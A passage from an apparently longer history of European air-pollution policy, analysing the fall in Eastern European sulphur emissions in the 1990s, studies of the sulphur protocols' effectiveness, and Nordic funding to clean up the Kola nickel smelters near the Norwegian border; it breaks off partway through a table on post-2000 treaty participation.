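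## 1989–2000: why Eastern European emissions fell

Sulphur emissions in the former Eastern bloc, excluding East Germany, fell by about 60 per cent between 1990 and 2000. They fell both in countries that had joined the convention's sulphur protocols and in those that had not. The table gives annual emissions in thousands of tonnes of sulphur dioxide, using data from *Twenty-five years of continuous sulphur dioxide emission reduction in Europe* (Vestreng, Myhre and colleagues, 2007). The Russian row covers roughly the European part of the country. The German row combines East and West Germany for the years before unification.

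| | 1980 | 1985 | 1990 | 1995 | 2000 | Change, 1990–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 7,323 | 6,350 | 6,113 | 3,101 | 2,263 | −63% |
| Ukraine | 3,849 | 3,463 | 3,921 | 2,342 | 1,599 | −59% |
| Poland | 4,100 | 4,300 | 3,278 | 2,381 | 1,507 | −54% |
| Czech Republic | 2,257 | 2,277 | 1,876 | 1,090 | 264 | −86% |
| Slovakia | 780 | 613 | 542 | 239 | 127 | −77% |
| Hungary | 1,633 | 1,404 | 1,011 | 705 | 486 | −52% |
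| Bulgaria | 2,050 | 2,314 | 2,007 | 1,477 | 918 | −54% |
| Germany | 7,514 | 7,732 | 5,289 | 1,708 | 630 | −88% |

Western Europe made about three quarters of the continent's emissions cuts in the 1980s, but Eastern Europe made about 80 per cent of the cuts in the 1990s.

Many of these numbers are estimates. Figures that governments reported and EMEP's reviewers accepted make up only about 60 per cent of the series from 1990 onwards, and less for the 1980s. The Russian row comes from the RAINS model and interpolation. Still, air measurements broadly support the trend. In the Czech Republic, Latvia and Lithuania, sulphur dioxide concentrations fell by about as much as reported emissions, with differences of no more than about 5 percentage points. In Belarus and Slovakia, reported emissions fell by 80 to 85 per cent, but concentrations fell by only 60 to 65 per cent. Vestreng and colleagues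 suspect that the location of the stations explains this gap, since a station near a neighbouring country's power plants also measures that country's sulphur.

### Lost output and gas in the former Soviet Union

Sokolovsky reports in the UNECE history that emissions in European Russia fell by 50.3 per cent between 1980 and 1993, which would leave about 3.6 million tonnes in 1993. The table shows a fall of only 17 per cent by 1990. If the two sources are comparable, two thirds of the reduction came between 1990 and 1993, when the Soviet economy collapsed.

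The comparison may be unfair to the Soviet gas programme, because Sokolovsky presumably used official figures, which could place more of the fall before 1990 than the RAINS estimates do. By the RAINS estimates, however, the programme was far behind schedule. The planned cut for the European part of the Soviet Union was 43 per cent by 1993, which at an even pace would have meant 33 per cent by 1990. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Moldova and the three Baltic republics together emitted only 9 per cent less in 1990 than in 1980. Either the conversions came late, or industrial growth elsewhere offset the reductions.

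Ukraine is the clearest case of emissions following output. Its recorded national output fell by well over half during the 1990s and its sulphur emissions fell by 59 per cent, so a unit of output released about as much sulphur at the end of the decade as at the beginning. Closed steelworks and idle power stations would produce that result without any environmental policy. Ukraine's economy began to grow again in 2000, but by 2004 its estimated emissions had fallen by another 28 per cent.

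Eastern Europe's sulphur emissions were high to begin with. Viguier (1999), in *Emissions of SO2, NOx and CO2 in Transition Economies*, compared Hungary, Poland and Russia with France, Britain and the United States from 1971 to 1994, and found that the three Eastern economies had high emissions relative to their output. When such an economy shrinks, its sulphur emissions fall by more than a Western economy's would in a recession of the same size.

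### East Germany after unification

Germany's sulphur dioxide emissions fell by 4.7 million tonnes in the 1990s, the largest fall in Europe. Most of this fall was probably in the former East Germany, because by 1990 West German power companies had already fitted their large stations with the flue-gas cleaning that the 1983 order required. The two German states' combined emissions were higher in 1985 than in 1980, which suggests that the East's use of brown coal was growing fast.

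German unification brought nearly every possible cause of lower emissions at once. East German industry lost most of its customers within months of adopting the West German currency in July 1990. Households replaced brown-coal stoves with gas and oil heating. West German law, including its emission limits for power stations, applied in the East after a transition period, and Western companies had the money to rebuild the plants worth keeping and close the others. The emission totals don't show how many tonnes each of these changes removed. There is little reason to credit the first sulphur protocol with any of the reductions, because East Germany never ratified it and the West German law was a response to alarm about West German forests.

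### The Czech fall, step by step

The causes can be separated much better for the Czech Republic. *Decomposition Analysis of Air Pollutants During the Transition and Post-Transition Periods* (Ščasný, Ang and Rečka, 2019) uses a register of how much sulphur dioxide every large combustion plant in the country released from each fuel. These plants produced about 80 per cent of Czech sulphur emissions.

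The total can be written as a product:

$$E = Q \times \frac{F}{Q} \times \frac{E}{F}$$

$E$ is the sulphur dioxide emitted by the large plants, $Q$ is the economy's inflation-adjusted output, and $F$ is the fuel the plants burned. Emissions can therefore fall because the economy shrinks, because it uses less fuel per unit of output, or because each unit of fuel releases less sulphur.

From 1990 to 2016, output rose by almost 64 per cent, fuel use fell by a little over 35 per cent, and sulphur emissions fell from 1,575,000 tonnes to 74,000. Fuel use per unit of output therefore fell to about 40 per cent of its 1990 level (0.65 ÷ 1.64). Total emissions fell to 4.7 per cent of their 1990 level, so emissions per unit of fuel fell to about 7 per cent (0.047 ÷ 0.65).

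The three changes multiply, so they cannot be added up directly in tonnes. The usual solution is to take logarithms, which turn a product into a sum, and then convert back. The contribution of a factor $x$ is

$$\Delta E_x = \frac{E_1 - E_0}{\ln E_1 - \ln E_0}\;\ln\frac{x_1}{x_0}$$

where 0 marks the first year and 1 the last. For the Czech plants the first fraction comes to 491,000 tonnes. Multiplying it by the logarithm of 1.64 gives the effect of growth, an extra 243,000 tonnes.

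| Factor | Level in 2016 (1990 = 1) | Effect on yearly emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.64 | +243,000 |
| Fuel per unit of output | 0.40 | −454,000 |
| Sulphur dioxide per unit of fuel | 0.072 | −1,290,000 |
| All three | 0.047 | −1,501,000 |

Cleaner fuel and cleaner burning accounted for about three quarters of the reduction. The period runs well past 2000, but most of the fall came before then. All Czech sources together emitted only 264,000 tonnes in 2000, so the large plants had made at least 87 per cent of their reduction by that year.

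Recession explains little of the fall in emissions. Czech output dropped sharply after 1989 and took about a decade to recover. If emissions had followed output, they would have recovered too. Closures did lastingly reduce the second factor, fuel burned per unit of output, because industry shrank from more than a third of the economy to a quarter and mining from 5 per cent to 1.4 per cent. A country that replaces steel with banking burns less fuel per unit of output even if no boiler becomes more efficient, and this simple split does not separate such shifts between industries from gains in efficiency.

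Ščasný and colleagues also divide the third factor, sulphur released per unit of fuel, separating the effect of switching fuels from that of lower emissions from the same kind of fuel, with yearly results from 1995. In 1996, the factor cut emissions by 6.1 per cent, of which about 4 points came from switching. In 1997, switching contributed 0.9 points and lower emissions from the same kind of fuel contributed 20.9. This second category combines flue-gas cleaning with the use of less sulphurous brown coal. Power companies were by then installing equipment quickly to meet a deadline.

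Czechoslovakia's Air Quality Act of 1991 gave existing large plants until 1998 to meet strict emission limits. Emissions from large plants fell by an average of 21 per cent a year up to 1999, by which time all the plants complied, and then hardly changed until 2007. This timing fits the law very well, whereas there is no particular reason why a fall caused mainly by market forces would have stopped in 1999. Slovakia inherited the act when the federation split, and its emissions fell by 77 per cent in the decade.

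The contrast with Ukraine is sharpest between 1995 and 2000. Czech emissions fell by 76 per cent in those years, although output had stopped collapsing. Polish emissions fell by 37 per cent while Poland's economy grew by about 5 per cent a year.

Why the Czech parliament and its federal counterpart wanted such a law remains an open question. Northern Bohemia, southern Saxony and part of Lower Silesia formed the "Black Triangle", which had some of the dirtiest air in Central Europe, and the first elected government had voters in northern Bohemia. Ščasný and colleagues add that several of the new policies were meant to bring the country into line with European Community law. The Czech Republic joined the European Union only in 2004, but a government hoping to join had to show long before then that its power stations could meet Community rules.

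### Poland outside the protocol

Poland never joined the first sulphur protocol and did not ratify the second, so it had no binding limit on its sulphur emissions under the convention in these years. Romania also stayed outside the protocols. If the protocols had made a large difference, one would expect Poland's emissions to have fallen less than its neighbours' did. The next table compares emissions with their 1980 level.

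| | 1990 | 1995 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside the 1985 protocol** | | | |
| Poland | −20% | −42% | −63% |
| Romania | +24% | −16% | −31% |
| **Parties** | | | |
| Hungary | −38% | −57% | −70% |
| Czechoslovakia and successors | −20% | −56% | −87% |
| Russia | −17% | −58% | −69% |
| Belarus | +20% | −54% | −78% |
| Ukraine | +2% | −39% | −58% |
| Bulgaria | −2% | −28% | −55% |

In 1990, three years before the deadline, Hungary was the only Eastern party to have achieved the 30 per cent cut, helped by its new nuclear power station. Poland was level with Czechoslovakia and ahead of the other four. By 2000 Poland had cut its emissions by more than Ukraine or Bulgaria but by less than the other Eastern parties. This also far exceeded the 37 per cent cut set for Poland in the 1994 protocol, which it had not ratified.

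Romania's record suggests the opposite, since it was not a party and did worse than every country that was. With only two non-parties, Poland and Romania, the conclusion depends on which countries are compared, and both differ from their neighbours in more than their treaty status. Romania had a slower and more confused transition. Poland depended on coal far more than Hungary did, began its market reforms early, and soon received Western money for environmental projects.

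Poland was a party to the convention, its scientists worked in EMEP, and its officials attended the same meetings as everyone else. Its record is good evidence that an Eastern government could make deep cuts without the legal obligation in the 1985 protocol, but much weaker evidence of what would have happened in Europe without the convention.

### Countries that had already cut

Any comparison of parties with non-parties is subject to what statisticians call selection, because joining was voluntary. A government that expected its emissions to fall anyway could promise a reduction without taking further action, while one that expected them to rise had reason not to join. The parties would then show larger cuts than the non-parties even if the protocol had no effect.

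Western Europe shows how strong selection could be. Of the eleven Western European signatories with separate figures in the table by Vestreng and colleagues, nine had already cut their emissions by more than 30 per cent by 1985, the year they signed. France had cut its emissions by 53 per cent, largely by opening nuclear power stations, Sweden by 46 per cent and Italy by 41. These figures include later revisions, so the governments may not have known the exact size of their cuts, but they can hardly have missed reductions this large. Britain, which refused to sign, had cut its emissions by 23 per cent. Ireland was an exception, as it did not join despite a cut of 37 per cent.

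Selection was less clear-cut in the East. Polish and Bulgarian emissions were both higher in 1985 than in 1980, yet Bulgaria joined and Poland did not. Eastern governments based their decisions partly on what they expected from their energy plans and partly on what Moscow wanted.

Finus and Tjøtta (2003) estimated how much each government would have cut sulphur emissions for its own benefit alone. According to Isaksen's *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?* (2018), they found that the targets in the 1994 sulphur protocol were very close to these estimates. On their model, governments had mostly promised cuts that suited them individually.

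### What the statistical studies found

In the first well-known estimate of the protocols' effects, published in 1997, Murdoch, Sandler and Sargent concluded that the 1985 sulphur protocol had worked better than the one on nitrogen oxides. They used data on 25 European countries from 1980 to 1990 and a model in which one country's emissions depend partly on those of its neighbours. Isaksen objects that their sample contained only countries covered by the protocols. Without other countries for comparison, the study could show that sulphur was easier to cut than nitrogen oxides, but not what would have happened without a treaty.

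Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, studied 19 European countries from 1980 to 1994. The parties had made significant cuts, but the researchers found no significant effect of the protocol itself after accounting for how countries chose to join. Naughton (2010) reached the same conclusion about both sulphur protocols, using data on 16 European countries from 1980 to 2000. These samples are small, and because they begin in 1980, they contain little information about each country's emissions trend before the protocol.

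Aakvik and Tjøtta (2007), in *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, collected data on 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change in the parties' emissions growth rate after the protocol and subtracts the change in the non-parties' rate. If emissions growth fell from 1 to −5 per cent a year in the parties and from 2 to −1 per cent elsewhere, the drops would be 6 and 3 percentage points, and the method would attribute the 3-point difference to the protocol.

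The simplest model gave an effect of 6.2 per cent a year. A model that allowed each country its own underlying growth rate gave half that, 3.1 per cent. Much of the apparent effect therefore reflected differences between the countries that joined and those that stayed out, which is what selection would produce.

Even a reduction of 3.1 per cent a year adds up to 22 per cent over the eight years from 1986 to 1993. But the standard error was 2.1 percentage points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 44 per cent cut over the period to an 8 per cent increase. Aakvik and Tjøtta also assigned 1,000 imaginary protocols to countries at random and checked how often chance produced an effect as large as the real one. The result depended on how they drew the imaginary members, and they wrote that they could not reach a definitive conclusion. In the version published in 2011, *Do collective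 actions clear common air?*, they allowed each country's trend to curve as well as slope, and found no significant effect of either sulphur protocol.

The 2007 draft also counted the Czech Republic and Slovakia from 1991 as outside the first protocol, although Czechoslovakia had ratified it in 1986, and counted East Germany as inside, although it had never ratified. Placing two of the countries where emissions fell fastest among the outsiders would make the protocol look less effective than it was. All 30 countries were European, so the outsiders could copy the parties' laws or buy the same equipment, which would also shrink the measured difference between the two groups.

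Isaksen tries to avoid the problems posed by curved trends and by European countries outside the protocol. He uses estimates of worldwide emissions from 1970 to 2008 to build a "synthetic" twin for each party, a weighted average of countries outside the protocol. He chooses the weights so that the twin matches the real country as closely as possible before the treaty. A twin might be 60 per cent Japan and 40 per cent Australia. If emissions start at 100 for both, and fall to 70 in the real country but 90 in its twin, the estimated effect is a reduction of 20 points.

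By this method, parties to the 1985 protocol emitted 23 per cent less than their twins after five years and 22 per cent less after ten. This is by far the most favourable result for the treaty, and Isaksen's explanation of why earlier studies missed it is plausible. If a protocol makes emissions bend downwards, a model that fits a separate curved trend for each country may absorb the bend into the trend and show no effect from the protocol.

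The timing of the effect is harder to accept. Isaksen measures it from 1980, the protocol's base year, because governments may have acted in anticipation. On that measure, the whole effect appeared by 1985, the year the protocol was signed, and the gap did not widen over the next five years. When the starting point is 1987, the year the protocol took effect, the estimate is small and insignificant. Governments may have been responding to the convention itself or preparing for a target they expected, although nobody had yet proposed 30 per cent in 1980. France's reactors and the jump in oil prices would produce the same pattern, and matching countries' emissions before 1980 does not control for causes that arose later. Isaksen acknowledges in a footnote that countries with falling emissions may simply have been readier to ratify.

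The study deliberately excludes the former Soviet republics, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Germany, because the end of communism would obscure any effect of a treaty. The twelve parties in its main sample are all Western, so it offers no evidence about Eastern Europe. The exclusion is sensible, but it also reflects the fact that statistics of this kind cannot separate the effect of the protocol from that of the collapse of communism in the countries where emissions fell most.

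Byrne cites industrial decline and energy policy as the explanation for the 30 per cent cuts. That seems right for the Soviet republics and Bulgaria up to 1995, but it does not fit the Czech power stations, whose owners spent heavily on cleaning up emissions because a law required it.

### The case for an indirect effect

Defenders of the convention can accept most of this and reply that it worked mainly by spreading knowledge rather than through its legal targets. Governments learned from it what acid rain did and where it came from, and their domestic critics could quote it. Its working groups also developed methods that national and European laws later used. If that is how the convention worked, Poland benefited along with the parties, and a study comparing the two would find little difference, just as it would if the convention had done nothing.

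The introduction to the UNECE history argues that shared knowledge helped cut emissions. The parties continued UNECE's seminars on removing sulphur and added work on defining the best available techniques. The introduction argues that the large reductions would have been impossible without such technology, which is true of the Czech ones. But Germany and Japan had developed the equipment for their own power stations, and manufacturers were eager to sell it. The seminars may have saved Eastern engineers some time, but the engineers had mostly lacked money and a government that insisted on reductions. The Finnish Environment Institute (SYKE), summarising an article in the journal *Ambio*, likewise credits cooperation between scientists and policymakers for much of Europe's progress. Both accounts come from institutions that took part in the cooperation.

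By 1989, Eastern European governments faced domestic pressure over pollution. That November, people in Teplice, in northern Bohemia, demonstrated against the smog several days before the revolution began in Prague. In Sofia, the opposition group Ecoglasnost collected signatures while delegates from East and West attended an environmental conference that had grown out of the Helsinki Final Act. The Bulgarian case supports the convention's defenders, since foreign delegates gave the protesters an audience and some protection. The Teplice protest does not, because people there knew how bad their air was without a treaty.

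The link through European law is the easiest to document. Byrne names two European Community directives that were specifically linked to the convention. One, from 1984, provided for emission limits at new industrial plants, and the other, from 1988, set reduction targets for existing large combustion plants. Both predated the Czechoslovak act of 1991, and a government that wanted to join the Community had to take them seriously. So the convention may well have influenced Czech emissions through Community law, even though the Czech Republic joined the second sulphur protocol only in 1997, when its power companies were already close to their deadline.

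The 1988 directive followed West Germany's 1983 order, and West Germany would probably have pressed the Community for common limits even without the convention. The convention gave West Germany a second forum in which to argue for limits, allies outside the Community, and emission figures that its opponents had helped to produce. The drafting files of the directive and the Czechoslovak act may show how much these added, but none of the statistical studies uses them.

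## From the late 1980s: Nordic payments for pollution cuts in the East

From the late 1980s, Norway and Finland offered to help pay for cleaner plants across the border, because cutting their own emissions could do little for the land around the nickel smelters at Nikel and Zapolyarny, just inside Russia. Sulphur emissions fell across most of Eastern Europe in the 1990s, but in the late 2010s these two smelters still released about five times as much sulphur dioxide as all of Norway.

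### Why a downwind state might pay

A government that wants less acid on its own soil should compare prices per tonne kept off that soil, wherever the chimney stands. Paying abroad is the better buy if

$$\frac{c_a}{s_a} < \frac{c_h}{s_h}$$

Here $c$ is the cost of removing a tonne of sulphur dioxide, and $s$ is the share of a source's sulphur that lands in the paying country. The subscripts stand for abroad and home.

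Around 2000 Norway taxed fuel oil at 7 øre a litre for each quarter of a per cent of sulphur in it, or roughly NOK 16,000 per tonne of sulphur dioxide. Oil users had reason to make any emission cut that cost less than the tax, so the remaining cuts probably cost at least that much. In EMEP's table for 2000, 28 per cent of Norway's sulphur emissions fell on Norway itself. At that cost, Norway would have spent about NOK 57,000 on domestic cuts for each tonne kept off its own ground.

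The Nordic Investment Bank's *Environmental investment in the Kola Peninsula* (2001) put the cost of modernising Russia's Kola smelters at about $93.5 million. The five Nordic governments owned the bank at the time. The sum was about NOK 840 million, or NOK 92 million a year when spread over 15 years at 7 per cent interest. If the project removed 60,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, a little over half of what the plants at Nikel and Zapolyarny together released in 2018, the cost would be about NOK 1,500 a tonne, a tenth of the Norwegian cost. Running costs would raise that figure, and selling the captured sulphur as acid would lower it.

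At that price, Norway does better by paying abroad if more than 2.7 per cent of the smelter's sulphur lands in Norway. If the project removed only 20,000 tonnes, the threshold would be 8 per cent. For Russia as a whole the share was 0.6 per cent, but most Russian sources are far from Norway, while Nikel is a few kilometres away. Norway also had few emissions of its own left to cut. Barents Observer, a news site in northern Norway, put the two plants' sulphur dioxide emissions at about five times the total from all Norwegian sources.

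### The Kola smelters

Finnish prospectors found nickel east of the Pasvik River in 1921, when the area belonged to Finland. According to *Svanvik monitoring station*, a page by the Norwegian Institute for Air Research (NILU), a smelter followed in the 1930s, and the Soviet Union rebuilt it after taking the territory in the war. The builders put the smelter north of the town of Nikel. In winter the wind blows mostly from the south, so the smoke drifted away from the townspeople and towards Norway.

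A plant at Zapolyarny concentrated the local ore and pressed it into briquettes, the smelter at Nikel melted these into an intermediate product called matte, and the works at Monchegorsk, about 130 kilometres south of Murmansk, refined the matte into metal. Monchegorsk also had its own furnaces and released more than 200,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year in the 1980s, but it lies much further from Norway. The Nikel and Zapolyarny plants, jointly known as Pechenganikel, caused most of the pollution at the border.

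Pollution was worst when these plants also smelted ore from Norilsk in Siberia, which contains far more sulphur than local ore. *Grenseområdene Norge-Russland*, NILU's yearly report on the border (Berglen, Nilsen and colleagues, 2019), puts the emissions of Nikel and Zapolyarny at over 400,000 tonnes a year in the 1970s and 1980s, about 250,000 in 1988–1991 and about 100,000 in 2018. The Moscow Times (2020) also gives a peak of 400,000 tonnes but dates the smelting of Norilsk ore to the late 1980s and early 1990s. NILU's dates are safer to rely on because it had instruments near the border throughout.

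NILU (2004) found from measurements and models that the emissions had badly affected land within 20 to 50 kilometres of the plants, where most of the harm to forests and other vegetation occurred. Concentrations of nickel and copper in the air were 10 to 20 times as high in the border areas as in southern Norway, and 60 to 150 times as high in the town of Nikel. Unlike the slow acidification of southern Norway's lakes, these were the effects of gas and metal dust near a source, and their origin was clear without a source–receptor matrix.

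### Offers, delays and a grant

The first Nordic money paid for pollution monitoring. Between 1988 and 1991, Norway funded several monitoring stations on Soviet territory as part of a joint survey of the border area. A decade earlier, the Soviet government had refused to tell EMEP where its emissions came from. Now it let a NATO member pay for instruments beside one of its largest smelters. By then it had little secrecy to lose there, because the plant was visible from the Norwegian side.

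Public anger in the north pushed Norwegian politicians towards paying for more than instruments. Bellona (2021), a Norwegian environmental group, claims that about 40 per cent of northern Norway's residents were active in the "Stop the Soviet Death Clouds" campaign in the early 1990s. That figure is believable only if it includes people who just signed a petition. Barents Observer's *26 years on, Russian death clouds still descend on Norwegian borderlands* reports that the movement got the attention of Norway's top government leaders.

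Around 1990 the Finnish metals company Outokumpu offered to rebuild the smelters with its own furnace technology, and Norway promised to contribute about NOK 300 million. The Soviet government could not find the rest of the money before the Soviet Union dissolved. Norway and Russia signed an environmental agreement in 1992 and set up a joint commission, but Norilsk Nickel, the company that owned the smelters, was being privatised, and a bank run by Vladimir Potanin took control of it in the mid-1990s. Whether Russian ministers could keep their promises about the smelters then depended on how much control their ministries had over the company. *Norilsk nickel* (Kotov and Nikitina, 1996), a Russian account, calls the company "an old polluter" with which Russia itself was wrestling.

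Norilsk Nickel hired NIB as financial and technical adviser on the project in 1997. The parties signed the financing agreement in December 2001, and work was to begin immediately. Norway would give NOK 270 million, then about $30 million, Sweden would provide help worth $3 million, and NIB would lend $30million. The company had to find about $30 million more and repay the loan, so the Norwegian and Swedish contributions covered roughly a third of the cost.

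The company never modernised the smelter and kept smelting at Nikel until 2020. In 2018, seventeen years after the agreement, the two plants still released about 100,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide. Emissions had fallen a long way since 1990, but NILU was already reporting lower pollution at the border from 1989 onwards, well before the grant, and the earlier high emissions came from the Norilsk ore. Norway committed the NOK 270 million in 2001. That figure does not show how much Norway eventually paid or recovered, and it should not be counted as money spent on cleaner air.

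From 2004, however, the Norwegian stations recorded a marked rise in nickel and copper in the rain, as did Finnish stations. Berglen and colleagues could not explain the rise and noted that official Russian emission figures did not match it. A change in the ore or the process might account for it.

In 2011 the company was still essentially claiming to cause no pollution across the border, and insisting that only the plant had objective and reliable data, as Kireeva (2011) reported for Bellona. The Russian state's own weather service did not support these claims. Its Murmansk branch measured the air in Nikel and Zapolyarny and published joint reports with NILU. One of these, the Norwegian Environment Agency's *Russian-Norwegian ambient air monitoring in the border areas*, found that sulphur dioxide had exceeded Russian limits in both towns between 2009 and 2012, and Norwegian limits on the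 other side of the border in 2011 and 2012.

### The closure and the readings at Svanvik

In December 2016 the Norwegian environment minister, Vidar Helgesen, said that his Russian counterpart, Sergei Donskoi, had promised to make the Kola company a pilot project for the best available technology, according to Bellona (2016). Three weeks later Potanin told the newspaper Vedomosti that his company's biggest problem was environmental and that he would shut down smelting at Nikel, as Kireeva (2016) reported. The smelter closed on 23 December 2020.

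NILU's station at Svanvik, about a kilometre from the border and 8 kilometres west of Nikel, has taken measurements since 1974. The concentrations in the table are in micrograms of sulphur dioxide per cubic metre of air.

| Period | Emissions from Nikel and Zapolyarny (tonnes a year) | Sulphur dioxide at Svanvik |
|---|---|---|
| 1988–1991 | about 250,000 | highest hour on record, 2,458, in 1990; winter mean last above 20 in 1989/90 |
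| 2018 | about 100,000 | highest hour 480; yearly mean 2.8 |
| 2021, after the closure | Nikel smelter closed; Zapolyarny not well known | low, and well within Norwegian limits |

Norway's current hourly limit is 350, and a place may exceed it 24 times a year. Svanvik exceeded it once in 2018. Its yearly mean was close to that of clean air, but this was partly because of the wind and does not by itself show that the plants had largely been cleaned up. So close to a smelter the plume is narrow, and the concentration can rise from almost nothing to several hundred within minutes when the wind turns. In 2018 the wind blew from the smelter towards Svanvik only 7 per cent of the time, less than usual, and the mean there was half that of 2017. The mean was 8.4 at Karpdalen, which lies further north and gets the winter wind, and about 22 on the hill of Viksjøfjell, due north of Zapolyarny.

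Air quality met Norwegian limits in 2018, and *Luft- og nedbørkvalitet 2020* (Berglen, Nilsen and colleagues, 2021) reports that it also did so in the final year of smelting. The closure still made a clear difference. The Norwegian Environment Agency found that pollution in 2021 was at its lowest level in 48 years, according to High North News' *Great quality in Eastern Finnmark air*. *Grenseområdene Norge-Russland* (Berglen, Nilsen and colleagues, 2022) adds that Nikel's heating plant still polluted the air in the cold months. The Pasvik River also contained 70 to 80 per cent less nickel, cadmium and copper in 2021 than in the last five years before the closure, according to High North News' *Sharp Decrease in Heavy Metals in Norwegian-Russian Border River*.

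The company's claims vary. One of its managers told Bellona that ending matte production would halve the region's sulphur dioxide emissions compared with 2015, while *Nornickel shutters dirty copper smelter in push to go greener* gives a fall of 85 per cent over the same period. The figures may cover different areas or count different measures.

Some of the sulphur also moved elsewhere. The plan was to send the richest concentrate to Monchegorsk and to sell the concentrate with the most sulphur and the least nickel on the world market, leaving the buyers to deal with its sulphur. Norway's border district benefited regardless of how the buyers handled it, but emissions fell less worldwide than they did at Nikel.

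### Estonia, St Petersburg and Nordic finance

The five Nordic governments set up the Nordic Environment Finance Corporation (NEFCO) in Helsinki in 1990. It bought shares in companies and made loans for projects in Eastern Europe that would also reduce pollution in the Nordic countries. As a small investor, it could get a project started by taking on part of the risk, but it could not pay to rebuild a power industry.

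Estonia had such an industry in its two large power stations near Narva, across the Gulf of Finland from Helsinki, which burn oil shale, a rock high in ash and sulphur. Lime in the rock binds most of the sulphur in the furnace, but the stations burned so much shale that the remaining sulphur made Estonia one of Europe's largest emitters per head. Finland signed an air pollution agreement with Estonia in 1993 and supported projects there.

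Estonian sulphur dioxide emissions fell by about two thirds in the 1990s, largely because the oil-shale power stations generated less electricity after losing customers in the former Soviet Union. The next large cut came from new boilers in the mid-2000s, which burn the shale at a lower temperature so that the lime absorbs nearly all the sulphur. Estonia's EU accession treaty required it to aim for no more than 25,000 tonnes from oil shale by 2012. Nordic money and advice may have helped prepare for some of these cuts, but lost output and European law explain the size of the fall much better.

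Around St Petersburg, as elsewhere in European Russia, the air improved mainly because industry shrank and power stations burned more gas. The best-known Nordic project in the city was a sewage works in the south-west, which Soviet builders had begun in the 1980s but left unfinished when money ran out. NIB, NEFCO, the Finnish and Swedish governments and other lenders helped the city's water company finish it, and it opened in 2005. It served about 700,000 people whose sewage had previously flowed untreated towards the Gulf of Finland. By 2013, after further projects, the city treated about 98 per cent of its wastewater. These projects did not remove sulphur from the air, so they cannot count as a success for air pollution payments, but the sewage works does show that Nordic funding could lead to a finished plant in Russia.

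### Do payments reward delay?

The obvious objection is that the victims were paying. Under Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration, states were responsible for pollution they sent abroad, and Western governments had accepted since the early 1970s that polluters should bear the cost of control. A more practical objection is that the payments could give companies a reason to delay. Suppose that old furnaces cost a company $5 million a year more to run than new ones, and that neighbouring countries will give it $30 million to replace them, but only if it has not already done so. The company can wait almost six years for the grant and still come out ahead, and it might get the money sooner by threatening to pollute more.

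The political scientist Robert Darst studied these bargains in *Smokestack Diplomacy* (2001), which compares nuclear safety, air pollution and Baltic Sea pollution in the Soviet Union and five of its successor states. He had titled an earlier article on the subject "Bribery and Blackmail in East–West Environmental Politics".

Defenders of the payments can answer that Norway's only alternative was to wait. The convention had no penalties, Russia never ratified the second sulphur protocol, and in the 1990s the Russian state could barely pay its own employees.

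The company's conduct at Nikel looks to me more like indifference than extortion, and indifference is harder to overcome with a grant. Norway offered money for most of the 1990s, and the company still had the old smelter in 2020. That fits the objection, but it also fits a company that simply saw no profit in a new smelter. A company seeking a larger grant would have had good reason to publicize the harm it was doing to Norway, but in 2011 this one denied that its smoke crossed the border.

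The reply that nothing else was on offer is sound for the early 1990s but weaker for later years. By 2001 the owner was a profitable exporter that could have raised $93.5 million itself, and within a few years rising metal prices made it very rich. Norway had also found another way to put pressure on the company. Its sovereign wealth fund, which invests the country's oil revenue, blacklisted Norilsk Nickel about a decade before the closure, partly because of the Nikel plant. This cost the Norwegian budget nothing, but it did not produce quick results, and Potanin also had business reasons for closing an old and inefficient smelter. Still, by 2020 investors were closely examining the company's environmental plans, which probably mattered more to it than a $30 million grant.

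In St Petersburg, by contrast, the water company wanted the sewage works, which was already half built, and could repay loans from its customers' bills. It lacked only the capital. Anyone could check whether the plant was running. The owner at Nikel had access to capital but little reason to spend it there. The contrast rests on two projects, but it suggests that a downwind state should find out whether a polluter lacks the money or the incentive to cut pollution before it offers to pay.

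Norway could also have given the company less to gain from delay by releasing the grant only as measured emissions fell. The monitoring stations at Svanvik and Karpdalen could have shown a large reduction over several winters, although they could not have measured emissions to the nearest few thousand tonnes.

### After February 2022

Norway froze most official cooperation with Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, though the two countries still set fish quotas for the Barents Sea together. Finland halted its joint environmental projects, and NEFCO suspended its work in Russia. In September 2023 Russia left the Barents Euro-Arctic Council, where it had discussed the region's pollution with the Nordic countries for thirty years.

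Berglen, Uggerud and colleagues (2025) write in *Metaller, PCB, PAH og dioksiner i mose i Sør-Varanger* that all contact with Russia has been broken since 24 February 2022 and that little is known about how the Russian mines and smelters are operating. Before then, the Norwegian and Russian experts had met regularly. As recently as May 2019, they stood together on a hill in the Pasvik valley overlooking the Nikel smelter.

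Norway stopped measuring sulphur dioxide at Svanvik in January 2022, a few weeks before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, because the smelter had closed and an extensive programme no longer seemed necessary. The station at Karpdalen shut at the same time. The decision was reasonable while Norwegian officials could still ask their Russian colleagues what was happening at Zapolyarny, but it looks less sound now that they cannot.

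At Svanvik, NILU still measures ozone, metals in air and rain, and the main dissolved substances in rain. Its page on the station also lists long-term sulphur dioxide measurements at Viksjøfjell, but Berglen and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that Svanvik was the only site still operating. The last full year of sulphur dioxide readings there is therefore 2021.

Metal measurements are a partial substitute for the lost readings. Nickel, copper, cobalt and arsenic are characteristic of the smelters' emissions, so a large rise in all four at Svanvik would suggest that production near the border had increased. Researchers can also collect moss, which has no roots and takes up what falls on it from the air. A sample reflects two or three years of deposition, and the method requires no electricity or Russian permission. Either method could alert Norway to renewed smelting, but neither can show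 how much sulphur is crossing the border, because metal and sulphur dioxide levels did not rise and fall together even when both plants were running.

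## 2000–2026: the convention in the East before and after the invasion of Ukraine

Norway and Russia broke off their joint work on the Kola smelters in 2022, but both still belong to the convention. Since then Russia has lost its modelling centre and stopped paying for EMEP, the convention's monitoring programme. It was already staying out of the convention's newer protocols long before the invasion, and has ratified none later than the 1988 protocol on nitrogen oxides.

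### Members with few obligations

By 2002, nine of the twelve former Soviet republics outside the Baltic region had joined the convention. The table shows each country's participation in the convention and its protocols by the start of 2022. The dates for the financing protocol come from the Dutch government's treaty database.

| State | Joined the convention | Joined the EMEP financing protocol | Protocols on emissions |
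|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1980 | 1985 | sulphur 1985, nitrogen oxides |
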